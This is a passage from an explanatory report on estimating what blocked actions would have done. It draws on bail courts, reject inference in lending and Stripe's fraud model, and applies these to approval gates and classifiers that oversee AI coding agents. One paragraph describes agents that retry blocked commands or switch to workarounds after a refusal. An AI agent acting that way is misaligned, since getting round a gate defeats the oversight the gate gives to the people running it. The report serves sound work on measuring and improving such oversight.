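harm rate = (harm seen by the lenient reviewer − harm seen by the strict reviewer) / (share the lenient reviewer allows − share the strict reviewer allows).

For the two judges in the contraction example, the formula gives (9% − 5%) / (90% − 70%) = 20%, where each percentage is a share of that judge's whole caseload. But the rate for all defendants is at most 19%, because out of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge saw nine failures and detained ten people. The formula's figure is too high because it relies on the defendants about whom the judges disagree, who are riskier than average.

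Chen and colleagues prove that the formula gives the right answer only under a further condition. Among cases with the same recorded features, hidden danger must be unrelated to how much the decision depends on which reviewer makes it. Competent reviewers are likely to violate this condition, because they will agree about obviously safe cases and disagree mainly about doubtful ones.

Without that condition, the data still give a range. The analyst works out worst-case bounds from each reviewer's records, then keeps the highest minimum and the lowest maximum. In the example, the strict judge's records give 5% to 35% and the lenient judge's give 9% to 19%, so the combined range is 9% to 19%. Chen and colleagues calculate such a range for each kind of case, then train the model to keep its errors small even if the true value is at the worst point in the range.

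The researchers tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned each application to one at random and hid the repayment record whenever the officer refused the loan. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden factor related to repayment. Inverse propensity weighting based on the recorded features worked about as well as making no correction for the hidden records. The new methods' advantage grew as the hidden factor became more important. The range-based method predicted repayment better than the exact formula even when the formula's extra condition held, perhaps because the formula divides one uncertain estimate by another. The approach can work when officers differ as these simulated ones did, but real officers may differ less or in more complicated ways.

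### Assigning reviewers to AI agents at random

A company could apply these methods to an approval gate by randomly assigning an agent's proposals to reviewers or gate settings that differ in strictness. Suppose it considers two classifier settings acceptable and sends 10,000 proposals to each.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Actions allowed | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| Actions blocked | 500 | 200 |
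| Harmful actions that ran | 19 | 37 |

The lenient setting allowed 300 more actions than the strict one, including 18 more that were harmful. About 6% of the actions on which the settings disagree are therefore harmful, compared with 0.2% of those the strict setting allows.

The experiment also narrows the possible range of the strict setting's recall. From the strict setting's records alone, the company could only place recall between 0% and 96%. With the lenient setting's records, it can estimate that at least 18 of the 500 blocked actions were harmful, which raises the minimum to 18 out of 37, or 49%. The maximum falls to 92%, which is what recall would be if all 200 of the actions that both settings block were harmful.

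Chance could easily change these figures. The 95% range for the extra harmful actions is about 3 to 33. A company can reduce this uncertainty with software, though courts can't do the same with judges. As D'Amour notes, nobody can observe how a person would have decided the same case under different conditions, but anyone can rerun an automated system on past cases. The company could record both settings' decisions on every proposal while letting only one take effect. It would then know which 300 actions the lenient setting had allowed and the strict one would have blocked, and could count the harmful ones directly. If 18 were harmful, the 95% range would narrow to about 11 to 28.

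Two of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code each used part of this design. In the study of planted commands, human testers and the automated gate judged the same commands, but none of the commands ran, so there were no outcomes to compare. In the comparison of flagged sessions, the agents' actions had real effects, but users had chosen their own mode.

Human reviewers could undo the random assignment if they chose their own cases. Suppose experienced reviewers are strict and willing to take the riskiest work. The lenient reviewers would then handle mostly routine commands, and their low rate of damage would make the strict reviewers' refusals look unnecessary. The same could happen if reviewers passed difficult commands to colleagues. The company could guard against this by analysing each case under the reviewer originally assigned to it, even if someone else made the final decision.

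Agents can retry blocked commands, which creates a problem that bail courts don't have. If the company chose a reviewer at random for every command and half the reviewers were lenient, an agent that tried the same command five times would have a 97% chance of reaching at least one lenient reviewer. Assigning each session to one reviewer prevents this. But after the first refusal, the agent may try something else, so its later proposals can't be compared with those in other sessions. The company would have to compare total harm per session, including harm from the agent's workarounds, or study only the first action on which the settings disagree.

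Reviewers might also change outcomes in ways other than allowing or blocking actions. Arnold and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a serious problem for bail judges, who handle only one decision in a case. But a person overseeing an agent might correct its command, suggest a safer method or make a backup. If strict reviewers did this more often, fewer of the actions they allowed would do harm, and the company might wrongly attribute the reduction to their refusals.

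Even a perfectly run experiment would leave some actions untested. In the example, both settings blocked 200 of every 10,000 proposals, and those could be the most dangerous ones. Adding reviewers helps only if some of them would allow such actions, and a company may have good reason not to employ anyone who would approve deleting a production database.

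## Can missing outcomes be filled in by estimate?

When no reviewer will allow an action, an overseer can still estimate what its effects would have been. Lenders have tried this for decades because they have no repayment records for the people they turn away. In *reject inference*, they estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid and use the estimates to train or test a model.

### The main methods

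Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants, whom its current scoring model sorts into two groups.

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 450 | 100 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 45 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Rejected | 50 | 400 |

The simplest way for the lender to estimate what share of all 1,000 applicants would default is to count every rejected applicant as a default, which gives 75 + 450 = 525 defaults, or 52.5%. This assumes that the lender never rejected a good borrower, and a model trained on such labels learns largely to repeat the old decisions. Hospital records are often labeled the opposite way. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes prediction models trained on data that count untested patients as healthy. An overseer who treats every unflagged session as harmless makes the same assumption.

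Another method is extrapolation, in which the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, applies it to the rejected ones and labels as bad anyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, the invented lender would label nobody bad, because predicted risk is 10% in one group and 30% in the other. The estimate would then be 7.5%. Extrapolation assumes that recorded features predict default in the same way among rejected applicants as among accepted ones. Even if they do, as Tom (2024) points out in *Reject Inference*, labels produced by a model of approved applicants add no new information, although such a model may already extrapolate quite well.

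In *parceling*, the lender labels a random share of the rejected applicants in each group as bad. If it uses the default rates of accepted applicants, it labels 5 of the 50 and 120 of the 400, which brings the overall default rate to 20%. A lender who believes rejected applicants are twice as risky can double both rates, which brings the overall rate to 32.5%. The multiplier is the same kind of assumption as the ratio Γ in the earlier bounds, and the lender can't confirm it from its records either.

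*Reweighting*, which lenders also call augmentation, gives rejected applicants no labels. Instead, each accepted applicant stands in for the rejected ones in the same group, with a weight of

(accepted + rejected) / accepted.

The weights here are 1.11 in the lower-risk group and 5 in the higher-risk group, and the estimate is again 20%. This method, inverse propensity weighting by group, assumes that outcomes are missing at random. In *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found no study in which reweighting had significantly corrected the bias or improved a model.

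The same records have produced estimates of 7.5%, 20%, 32.5% and 52.5%. The lowest and highest are the worst-case bounds, and only the lender's assumptions determine where in that range the estimate falls.

The economist James Heckman's two-step correction allows for hidden reasons behind the lender's decisions. Suppose loan officers meet applicants and accept some who look poor on paper but seem reliable. Where officers accept 90% of a group, the accepted applicants are hardly unusual. Where they accept 10%, the few who got through probably impressed the officers a great deal. The first step estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance from the recorded features. If officers' hidden impressions follow a bell curve, this chance determines how favourable they were, on average, for the people accepted:

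average hidden advantage = φ(a) / Φ(a).

Here Φ(a) is the chance of acceptance, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. The advantage is about 0.2 standard deviations when officers accept 90% and 1.8 when they accept 10%. The second step adds the hidden advantage to the repayment model as an extra feature, so the model can separate it from the recorded features.

The correction assumes that the hidden factors affecting acceptance and repayment jointly follow a normal distribution. It is more credible if some feature affects acceptance but not repayment, such as which officer happened to receive the application. Mancisidor and colleagues report mixed results, and say the correction's main critics think it fails when selection bias is strong, which is when lenders most need it.

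*Self-learning* repeats extrapolation in rounds. The lender trains a model on accepted applicants, labels the rejected applicants about whom the model is most confident, adds them to the training data and retrains. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) explain that rejected applicants differ from accepted ones, so the first model may label them wrongly with high confidence, and the next model is then trained partly on those errors. Chang and Wiens's method for untested patients also alternates between estimating labels and retraining, but uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the part of the method meant to correct the estimates has no effect for those patients.

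### What rejected applicants' features leave out

A lender usually has full application forms from the people it rejected. The forms show what share of applicants of each description the lender rejected, but not what share of those people would have defaulted. Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, concluded that the distribution of rejected applicants can't help with reject inference unless the lender makes additional assumptions. The invented lender knows that it rejected 400 higher-risk applicants, so it knows that their default rate matters a great deal, but it doesn't know the rate. Similarly, a log of blocked commands shows which commands were blocked, but not which of them would have caused harm.

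Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, explain another of Hand and Henley's objections. If the old scoring model used a feature that helps predict default and the new model leaves it out, then accepted and rejected applicants who match on every feature the new model uses differ in risk. This biases both reweighting and extrapolation. The same problem would arise if a company replaced an approval gate that read project files with one that read only commands, and trained the new gate on the old one's decisions.

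Real information about rejected cases can help. Lenders sometimes buy credit bureau records showing how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Crook and Banasik describe a study of business leases in which using such records brought the estimated share of bad cases much closer to the true share. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent might be a blocked command that the user then runs by hand. But users will mostly run the commands they consider safe, so these results would also be a selected sample.

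Statisticians can also bring in information through a *shadow variable*, a recorded feature that predicts the outcome but doesn't itself influence whether anyone observes it. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined 9,780 loan applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of them. An earlier analysis he co-wrote had used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable because it had almost no effect on acceptance. Bücker found that it had almost no relation to default either. When he checked all 13 features, none that seemed unrelated to acceptance predicted default well enough to be useful. The estimates also gave a few accepted loans such large weights that the 4,000 loans provided only about as much information as 154 equally weighted cases.

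He found no usable shadow variable in 1.8 million applications to the online lender Lending Club either. The credit score was the best predictor of default, but it affected acceptance about five times as strongly. This is to be expected, because a lender that wants to predict default will use any feature that predicts it. A good approval gate will likewise use every sign of danger available to it. A shadow variable for a gate would have to be something in the log that the gate doesn't have access to, such as the agent's explanations of its commands, which Claude Code's classifier doesn't read. It would also have to be unrelated to anything else that influenced the gate, except through the harm itself.

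### Testing the methods on loans a lender would have refused

To test whether reject inference works, researchers need repayment records for people a lender would normally reject. Crook and Banasik had these records because a lender accepted almost everyone who applied for one product during part of 1997 and recorded whom it would usually have turned away.

Like many researchers in this field, they used AUC ("area under the curve"), the ranking measure from the heart-attack study described earlier. AUC here is the probability that a model gives a random applicant who defaults a higher risk score than a random applicant who repays. Suppose two people who default have scores of 30 and 50, and three who repay have scores of 10, 20 and 40. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings of a defaulter with a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores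 matters, so adding 20 points to every score wouldn't change the AUC.

When tested on all applicants, a model trained only on people the lender would have accepted had an AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.784 for a model trained on everyone. Even perfect reject inference could therefore have raised the AUC by only 0.002. Reweighting lowered it to 0.777.

The researchers then simulated a much stricter lender, which accepted only the safest fifth of applicants. Its model had an AUC of 0.865 among accepted applicants but 0.782 among all applicants, an overstatement that Crook and Banasik call "accept analysis delusion". The model classified 89% of accepted applicants correctly but only 70% of all applicants. Reweighting cut the AUC among all applicants to 0.737. Extrapolation, which they called "both useless and harmless", hardly changed the share classified correctly.

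Most of the strict lender's disadvantage came from not knowing the true share of bad applicants in the whole population. When the researchers used that share to set the lender's cut-off, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.6%, close to the 73.5% of a model trained on all applicants.

These results suggest that an approval gate that allows nearly everything may lose little average accuracy by training only on allowed actions. But AUC and the share of correct answers count every mistake equally, so a gate could be right about 99.9% of actions and still allow one that erases a production database.

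In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain. They had 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones, with 2,409 features for each. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the accepted loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the random sample.

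The researchers trained models with each method and tested them on the random sample. The last column of the table shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepts only the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, averaged over that range.

| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Call all rejected applicants bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
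| Label by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolate with a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's two-step correction | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Modified self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labeling every rejected applicant as bad did worst. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of those it accepted and 66% of all applicants were bad, then roughly 73% to 84% of those it rejected would have been bad. The method would have mislabeled about one in four to one in six rejected applicants.

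The best method was Kozodoi and colleagues' own version of self-learning. They first set aside the rejected applicants who were least like the accepted ones, because predictions about them would be unreliable, and those most like them, because they would add little. They then used a simple model to score the rest and labelled only those with the most extreme scores, marking more of them bad than good. They trained a more powerful model on the enlarged data and stopped when that model's estimated performance no longer improved. This method led to about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000 than a model that ignored rejected applicants.

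The first of these steps, filtering, contributed most of the improvement, so the method did best partly because it didn't guess about the most unfamiliar applicants. For an AI gate, the most unfamiliar cases would include actions that no reviewer ever allows, so an overseer who copied the method would learn little about them.

In simulations where the lender relied only on recorded features, the method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by ignoring rejected applicants. Heckman's correction did worse than the method unless hidden factors overrode more than 20% of the lender's decisions. Overrides that frequent are unlikely at an automated lender but quite possible where people approve an agent's commands. An overseer can't tell from the records how often overrides happen, and when they are rare, Heckman's correction can do worse than ignoring the blocked cases.

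### Using estimates to test a model

Lenders often choose between models by testing them on accepted applicants. The 2019 study by Kozodoi and colleagues ranked many versions of a model twice, first by AUC among accepted applicants and then by AUC in a sample that also included people the lender would have rejected. The rank correlation was only 0.013, so a version's rank among accepted applicants was almost useless for predicting its rank in the wider sample.

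Their 2024 study proposed *Bayesian evaluation*. The lender starts with a *prior*, an estimate of each rejected applicant's chance of default, which can come from its past scoring model. In each round, a computer randomly labels each rejected applicant good or bad according to that chance, so an applicant with a 70% prior is labeled bad in about seven out of ten rounds. The computer then calculates the new model's AUC, or any other measure, on the accepted and rejected applicants together. It repeats this until the average settles.

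With the Monedo data, the typical error in estimated AUC was 0.123 when the researchers tested on accepted applicants alone and 0.011 when they used Bayesian evaluation. Reweighting did not help, with an error of 0.128. For the share of bad loans among those accepted, Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender who used the method to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8%.

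This is a much larger improvement than any method achieved in training, but it depends on the prior. In most Bayesian statistics, new data correct the prior, but outcomes never arrive for rejected applicants, so any error in the prior remains. Repeating the random labelling removes only the noise from the labelling itself.

The invented gate described earlier let 97 harmful actions through and blocked 300 actions of unknown danger. With a prior of 10% for every blocked action, its estimated recall is about 24%, and 95% of the rounds fall between roughly 17% and 29%. With a prior of 50%, the estimate is about 61%, with a 95% range of roughly 58% to 63%. Both ranges are narrow, but they don't overlap, and we can't tell from the records which prior is closer to the truth.

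The method also tends to favour models whose predictions match the prior. If the old scoring model supplies the prior, applicants it scored as risky will usually receive bad labels, so a new model that repeats the old one's mistakes will look accurate.

Kozodoi and colleagues deliberately corrupted the prior in simulations to test how much its accuracy matters. The estimates were still closer to the truth than those from accepted applicants alone, because leaving out rejected applicants amounts to assuming they would repay like accepted ones, which is an even worse guess. The estimates became less accurate when hidden factors influenced acceptance. In the main simulation, the typical error in the share of bad loans fell from 20 percentage points to 9, which is still a serious error. Monedo's decisions were fully automated, so its old scores probably reflected most of the reasons for rejection.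 Scores for commands that people blocked may be much less reliable.

### Asking experts what would have happened

An overseer can also fill in missing outcomes from experts' judgement. The method of De-Arteaga and colleagues, described earlier, does this only where experts almost always agree. In their hotline experiments, these cases were calls with less than a 5% predicted chance of leading to an investigation. The method is a more cautious version of calling all rejected cases bad, because it doesn't fill in outcomes for rejected cases on which experts differ.

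The method assumes that experts who agree are usually right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts might instead agree because they share a misconception or bias. Agreement also means little if it comes from a rule. If company policy requires reviewers to refuse all outbound connections, they aren't each judging whether a connection is dangerous. Similarly, an automated gate that always gives the same answer to the same command is consistent even when it is wrong.

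*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies experts' estimates in a medical setting where the true outcomes can never be known. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors may withdraw life support if they expect no meaningful recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken. If a model is trained on data in which these deaths are labelled as failures to recover, it may largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

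The study included 2,497 patients. The outcome was known for 1,068, of whom 726 recovered. For the other 1,429, the outcome was unknown because of treatment limits or another fatal condition, such as organ failure. Three to five clinicians read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose among seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50%, and most answers were 1% or lower.

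Shen and colleagues trained models to predict the known outcomes, with a penalty of varying strength for predictions that differed from the clinicians' estimates for the other patients. They measured performance on the known outcomes with AUC and the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For the other patients, they measured the average distance between the models' predictions and the clinicians' estimates.

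| Neural network trained with | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from clinicians, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on clinicians' views | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on clinicians' views | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUC hardly changed, because the models kept ranking patients with known outcomes in much the same order, but their probabilities changed a lot. A model that gave every patient a 50% chance of recovery would have a Brier score of 0.25, and the model that agreed most with the clinicians did worse than that on patients with known outcomes. It had learned to give low chances even to people who recovered. The model with moderate agreement scored 0.230, slightly worse than giving everyone the 68% average recovery rate.

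Nobody can tell from these figures whether the clinicians or the first model were more accurate about the other 1,429 patients. Those patients may have been much sicker in ways that the model's few recorded features missed, or the clinicians may have shared the pessimism that led other doctors to stop treatment. Shen and colleagues treat agreement with the clinicians as a separate measure, and warn that closer agreement doesn't mean a model has estimated the true chances correctly.

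### When a person or an AI model labels a blocked action

When a person or a language model reads a blocked command and labels it harmful, they are estimating an outcome that never happened, just as a lender does when guessing that a rejected applicant would have defaulted. Labels that record only whether an action went beyond what the user had authorised don't require such a guess. The problem arises when someone uses labels to estimate how much harm a gate prevented.

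A gate tested against estimated labels can inherit the labeller's errors. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 proposed actions by reading only the text of the commands. The table compares Gate A, which also reads only the text, with Gate B, which inspects the scripts that each command would run.

| Kind of action | Number | Really harmful? | Judge's label | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious deletion of live data | 60 | Yes | Harmful | Blocks | Blocks |
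| Routine instruction that runs a destructive script | 40 | Yes | Safe | Allows | Blocks |
| Alarming command on test data | 30 | No | Harmful | Blocks | Allows |
| Ordinary command | 870 | No | Safe | Allows | Allows |

By the judge's labels, Gate A catches every harmful action and blocks no safe ones, while Gate B catches only 60 of 90 harmful actions (67%) and blocks 40 safe ones. In fact, Gate B makes no mistakes and Gate A misses 40% of the harmful actions, so a company that relied on this test would choose the worse gate. Training a gate on the judge's labels would create the same problem, because the gate would score better the more closely it copied the judge.

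Mistakes shared by the judge and the gate can make a poor gate look excellent, but the test can also underrate a good gate when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a judge recognises 90 of them but also mislabels 2% of the harmless ones. The judge would then label 288 actions harmful, 198 of them wrongly. A gate that catches 90% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones would block only about 83 of those 288, so its recall would appear to be 29% instead of 90%.

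Gates and judges built on similar language models may well make the same mistakes. Adding more AI judges doesn't solve this if they all read the same limited record. A judge that can inspect the script and the files it would touch is more likely to catch the destructive build instruction than five judges that see only the command.

Estimated labels can still be useful for choosing a general rule. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a language-model agent for payment-fraud detection, which has the same problem because nobody learns whether a blocked payment would have proved fraudulent. In a replay of past transactions, the researchers compared labels inferred from a lower risk level with the true labels. The system's recall was higher than a fixed model's by 12.3 percentage points with the inferred labels and by 15.0 points with the true ones. Both sets of labels led it to release the same family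 of blocked payments, though the group released was slightly broader with the inferred labels. The paper cautions that this agreement doesn't establish whether any individual blocked payment was fraudulent. The result is encouraging for blocked cases that resemble allowed ones, but it provides little evidence about actions unlike any the gate has allowed.

Choosing a good measure matters too. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) studied whether a lender should approve some rejected applicants as a test. They found that approving none of them was better for accuracy, but approving some improved the quality of the lender's rejections.

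An overseer can check a judge against the results of allowed actions, which are usually known. This will expose a judge that is often wrong about ordinary commands. But a judge that scores well on allowed actions may not do as well on blocked ones. Similarly, the models in Shen and colleagues' study ranked patients with known outcomes equally well but disagreed widely about patients whose outcomes were unknown.

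Reporting a range is more honest than treating the labels as facts. Suppose a judge labels 150 of the invented gate's 300 blocked actions harmful, and the overseer believes that 60% to 90% of those labels are right and that up to 10% of the other 150 actions were also harmful. The overseer would then estimate that the gate blocked 90 to 150 harmful actions. Since the gate let another 97 harmful actions through, its estimated recall is 48% to 61%. This range is narrower than the worst-case range of 0% to 76% only because of the overseer's beliefs about the judge's error rates. Nobody can measure those rates directly on blocked actions unless some of those actions run.

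## What is gained and risked by letting some blocked actions through?

The most direct way to learn what blocked actions would have done is to let a few of them run. If they are chosen at random, their outcomes fairly represent those of the other blocked actions, even if hidden factors influenced what the gate blocked. Lenders sometimes do this by approving loans at random, and Kozodoi and colleagues used a set of these loans as a test sample. But some of the released actions will do the damage the gate was meant to prevent.

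### How Stripe recovered its missing evidence

The payments company Stripe blocks online purchases that its model scores as likely fraud. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat explained how blocking these purchases left the company short of evidence. Stripe learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, which can take two months, and nobody disputes a payment that never went through. A year after training the first model, Stripe trained another with the same method and features, and it did much worse on test data.

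Manapat thought the main cause was the first model, which had removed most of the fraud from the records, but agreed that fraudsters also adapt. In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat wrote that a new model would be biased towards whatever fraud the old one had failed to stop.

Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Manapat illustrated this with invented figures for a million payments, where the model blocks any payment that scores above 50.

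| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated frauds in the whole group | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring ones, so the 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000. The model's recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. An analyst who forgot to scale up would compare 4,000 frauds with 14,000 and conclude that recall was only 29%. Of the 5,000 released payments, 1,000 were legitimate, so blocking everything above 50 would stop about 20,000 legitimate purchases.

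When Stripe trained its next model, it gave each released payment a weight of 20 and every other payment a weight of one, so that the training data resembled what Stripe would have seen without blocking.

Fraud is much rarer in practice than in these figures. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* puts it at roughly one payment in 1,000. If a million payments included 1,000 frauds and the model caught 89% of them, releasing 5% of the blocked payments would let through about 44 frauds. The recall estimate would then usually fall between 85% and 91%, which is still useful.

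### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

A blocked payment with a fraud score of 51 may well be legitimate, while one with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. If Stripe released both at the same rate, it would waste money on frauds from which it learned little. It therefore made release less likely as the score rose, with a chance of perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the highest scores. Manapat compared the cost of releasing payments to a budget, as if a risk team had agreed to lose $10,000 a month to fraud in exchange for information.

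Each payment that goes through then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of going through. Manapat worked through four payments.

| Score | Chance of going through | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Fraud | 1 |
| About 60 | 0.25 | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | Fraud | 5 |

The two payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud. The model's *precision*, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent, is therefore 5/9, or 0.56. Fraud has a total weight of 6, of which 5 lies above 50, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83.

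The same four rows can test other rules. Blocking above 40 would raise recall to 1 and precision to 0.6. Blocking above 62 would leave recall at 5/6 and raise precision to 1. Four payments are far too few to choose a rule, but with millions of them a company could compare any number of candidate models without putting each one into use, as an ordinary live trial would require.

### Why the weights give the right answer on average

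The method is inverse propensity weighting, and it is easy to show why it works. Let e be the chance that the gate lets a proposed action run, D = 1 if it runs, and Y = 1 if it would do harm. The estimated number of harmful actions is the sum, over all proposals, of

D × Y / e.

A harmful action with release probability e = 0.2 runs one time in five on average. It counts as five harmful actions when it runs and zero when it is blocked, so its average contribution is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, which is correct. In general, the average contribution is e × Y/e = Y, so the total is right on average for any mixture of actions and release rates.

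The proof requires the gate to record e, the true probability that it lets an action run, and then to decide at random with that probability. Outcomes are then missing at random by design, so hidden factors can't distort the estimate. The proof also requires e to be above zero (the overlap condition). If e is zero, the action never runs and always contributes zero to the estimate, so the method counts it as harmless without any warning.

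An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in any one month. If a blocked action is let through with probability e, a harmful one adds 1/e to the estimate when it is let through and 0 when it isn't, so the variance of its contribution is (1 − e)/e. That is 4 when e is 0.2, 19 when it is 0.05 and 9,999 when it is 0.0001. Suppose a gate blocks 100 harmful actions among many harmless ones, and the company tries to estimate how many were harmful.

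| Chance of release | Harmful actions that run, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 5 | 44 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 316 |

At a 1% release rate, there is a 37% chance that no harmful action runs, which would make the estimate zero. The estimate's accuracy depends mostly on how many harmful actions run, and a typical error of 10% requires between 50 and 100 of them. A company can't avoid this requirement by releasing a smaller share of a larger number of actions.

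Stripe ran into this problem when it tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window. A single released payment with a score of 100 could have a weight of 10,000, so the estimates changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

### Adding a prediction to steady the estimate

Stripe already had a good idea of what a payment with a score of 100 would turn out to be, but plain weighting ignores this. *Doubly robust* estimation uses it. The analyst starts with a prediction q of the chance that each action is harmful, then uses the released actions to correct the predictions. The estimated number of harmful actions is the sum of

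q + (D / e) × (Y − q).

If a payment with a weight of 10,000 turns out to be fraudulent, plain weighting adds 10,000 frauds to the total. If the model had given it a 99% chance of fraud, the correction adds only 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. But if the payment turns out to be legitimate, the correction subtracts 9,900, so the rare cases where the model is badly wrong still cause large jumps in the total.

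A doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the release probabilities are right, which is how it got its name. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) analyses this property in detail. Suppose a gate blocks 1,000 commands, 100 of them harmful, and releases 10% at random. About 100 commands run and ten do harm. If the model wrongly predicts a harm rate of 8%, it predicts 80 harmful commands in total and eight among those released. The correction is 10 × (10 − 8) = 20, which brings the total to the correct 100. Now suppose the predictions are right but the log wrongly records a release rate of 20%. Plain weighting gives 50, but the doubly robust estimate stays at 100 because the model correctly predicted ten harmful commands among those released, so there is nothing to correct. If both the predictions and the release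 probabilities are wrong, the estimate can be wrong.

Accurate predictions also provide a reason for release rates that fall with risk. Suppose the company limits the total damage it expects from releases and wants the most precise count of harmful actions. With plain weighting, a little calculus shows that it should release costlier actions less often, but equally costly ones all at the same rate, however likely they are to do harm. With doubly robust estimation and accurate predictions, the best rate is proportional to

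√((1 − p) / L),

where p is the chance that the action is harmful and L is the loss if it is. An action with a 51% chance of harm should then run seven times as often as an equally costly one with a 99% chance. An action that could cost 100 times as much should run a tenth as often. But if the company wants to estimate total losses instead of counting incidents, the costliest actions matter most to the answer, and the best rate becomes proportional to √(L × (1 − p)). The most precise design would then release more of the actions that could do the most damage.

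For a safety gate, the informative outcomes are the harmful ones, so gathering information conflicts with preventing harm. Recommendation systems don't have this conflict. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied how a service such as Spotify should randomise what it shows people in order to evaluate a planned system. In one simulation, the planned system chose among the ten most appealing of 10,000 items. Showing ten items that noisy estimates rated as appealing gave as accurate a result from 1,000 observations as showing items completely at random gave from 100,000. Users also saw better recommendations during the test.

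The advice to collect data where the planned system would behave differently from the current one still applies. A company considering a slightly looser gate should release actions just past the current threshold. It would learn little about that decision from releasing actions the looser gate would still block.

### Evaluating a new agent from an old one's records

Researchers use the same weights to evaluate systems that choose among many actions, such as an agent deciding which tool to use. This is off-policy evaluation. Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that the old agent chose action a in situation s, and π(a | s) the probability that the new one would. Each recorded outcome gets the weight

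π(a | s) / π₀(a | s).

If the old agent chose a tool 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 40% of the time, each recorded use counts four times. Dudík and colleagues compare this weighting with the *direct method*, which fits a model to the recorded outcomes and uses it to predict the outcomes of the new agent's choices. The direct method's estimates are usually steadier, but they are biased if the model is wrong. The doubly robust version adds weighted corrections to the predictions, as before.

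In *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, Li (2026) tested these methods on simulated office tasks with eleven tools, such as reading documents, closing tickets and applying discounts. The system that collected the data usually chose the cheapest permitted tool, but sometimes (30% of the time in most runs) it chose at random among the permitted actions, which included doing nothing. It recorded the exact probabilities of its choices. Each call ran in a freshly reset database, so Li could also run the new policies and compare the estimates with the policies' true scores.

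The better method depended on whether conditions had changed. In a stable setting with a simple prediction model, the direct method had an average error of 0.014 and the doubly robust method 0.027. When Li made services fail more often and information go out of date, the direct method's error rose to 0.095, while the doubly robust method's was 0.023. Predictions from old records became inaccurate when conditions changed, and the weighted outcomes corrected them. AI agents work in settings that change often, which favours the doubly robust method, though the evidence comes from synthetic tasks.

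Li deliberately studied single decisions. In a long session, an agent's first action changes every later situation, and the weights for successive steps multiply. If the new agent is certain to make a choice that the old one made half the time, the weight for that step is 2. After ten such steps, the combined weight is 1,024. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, note that the variance of one family of weighting methods grows exponentially with the number of steps.

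### Actions with no chance of running

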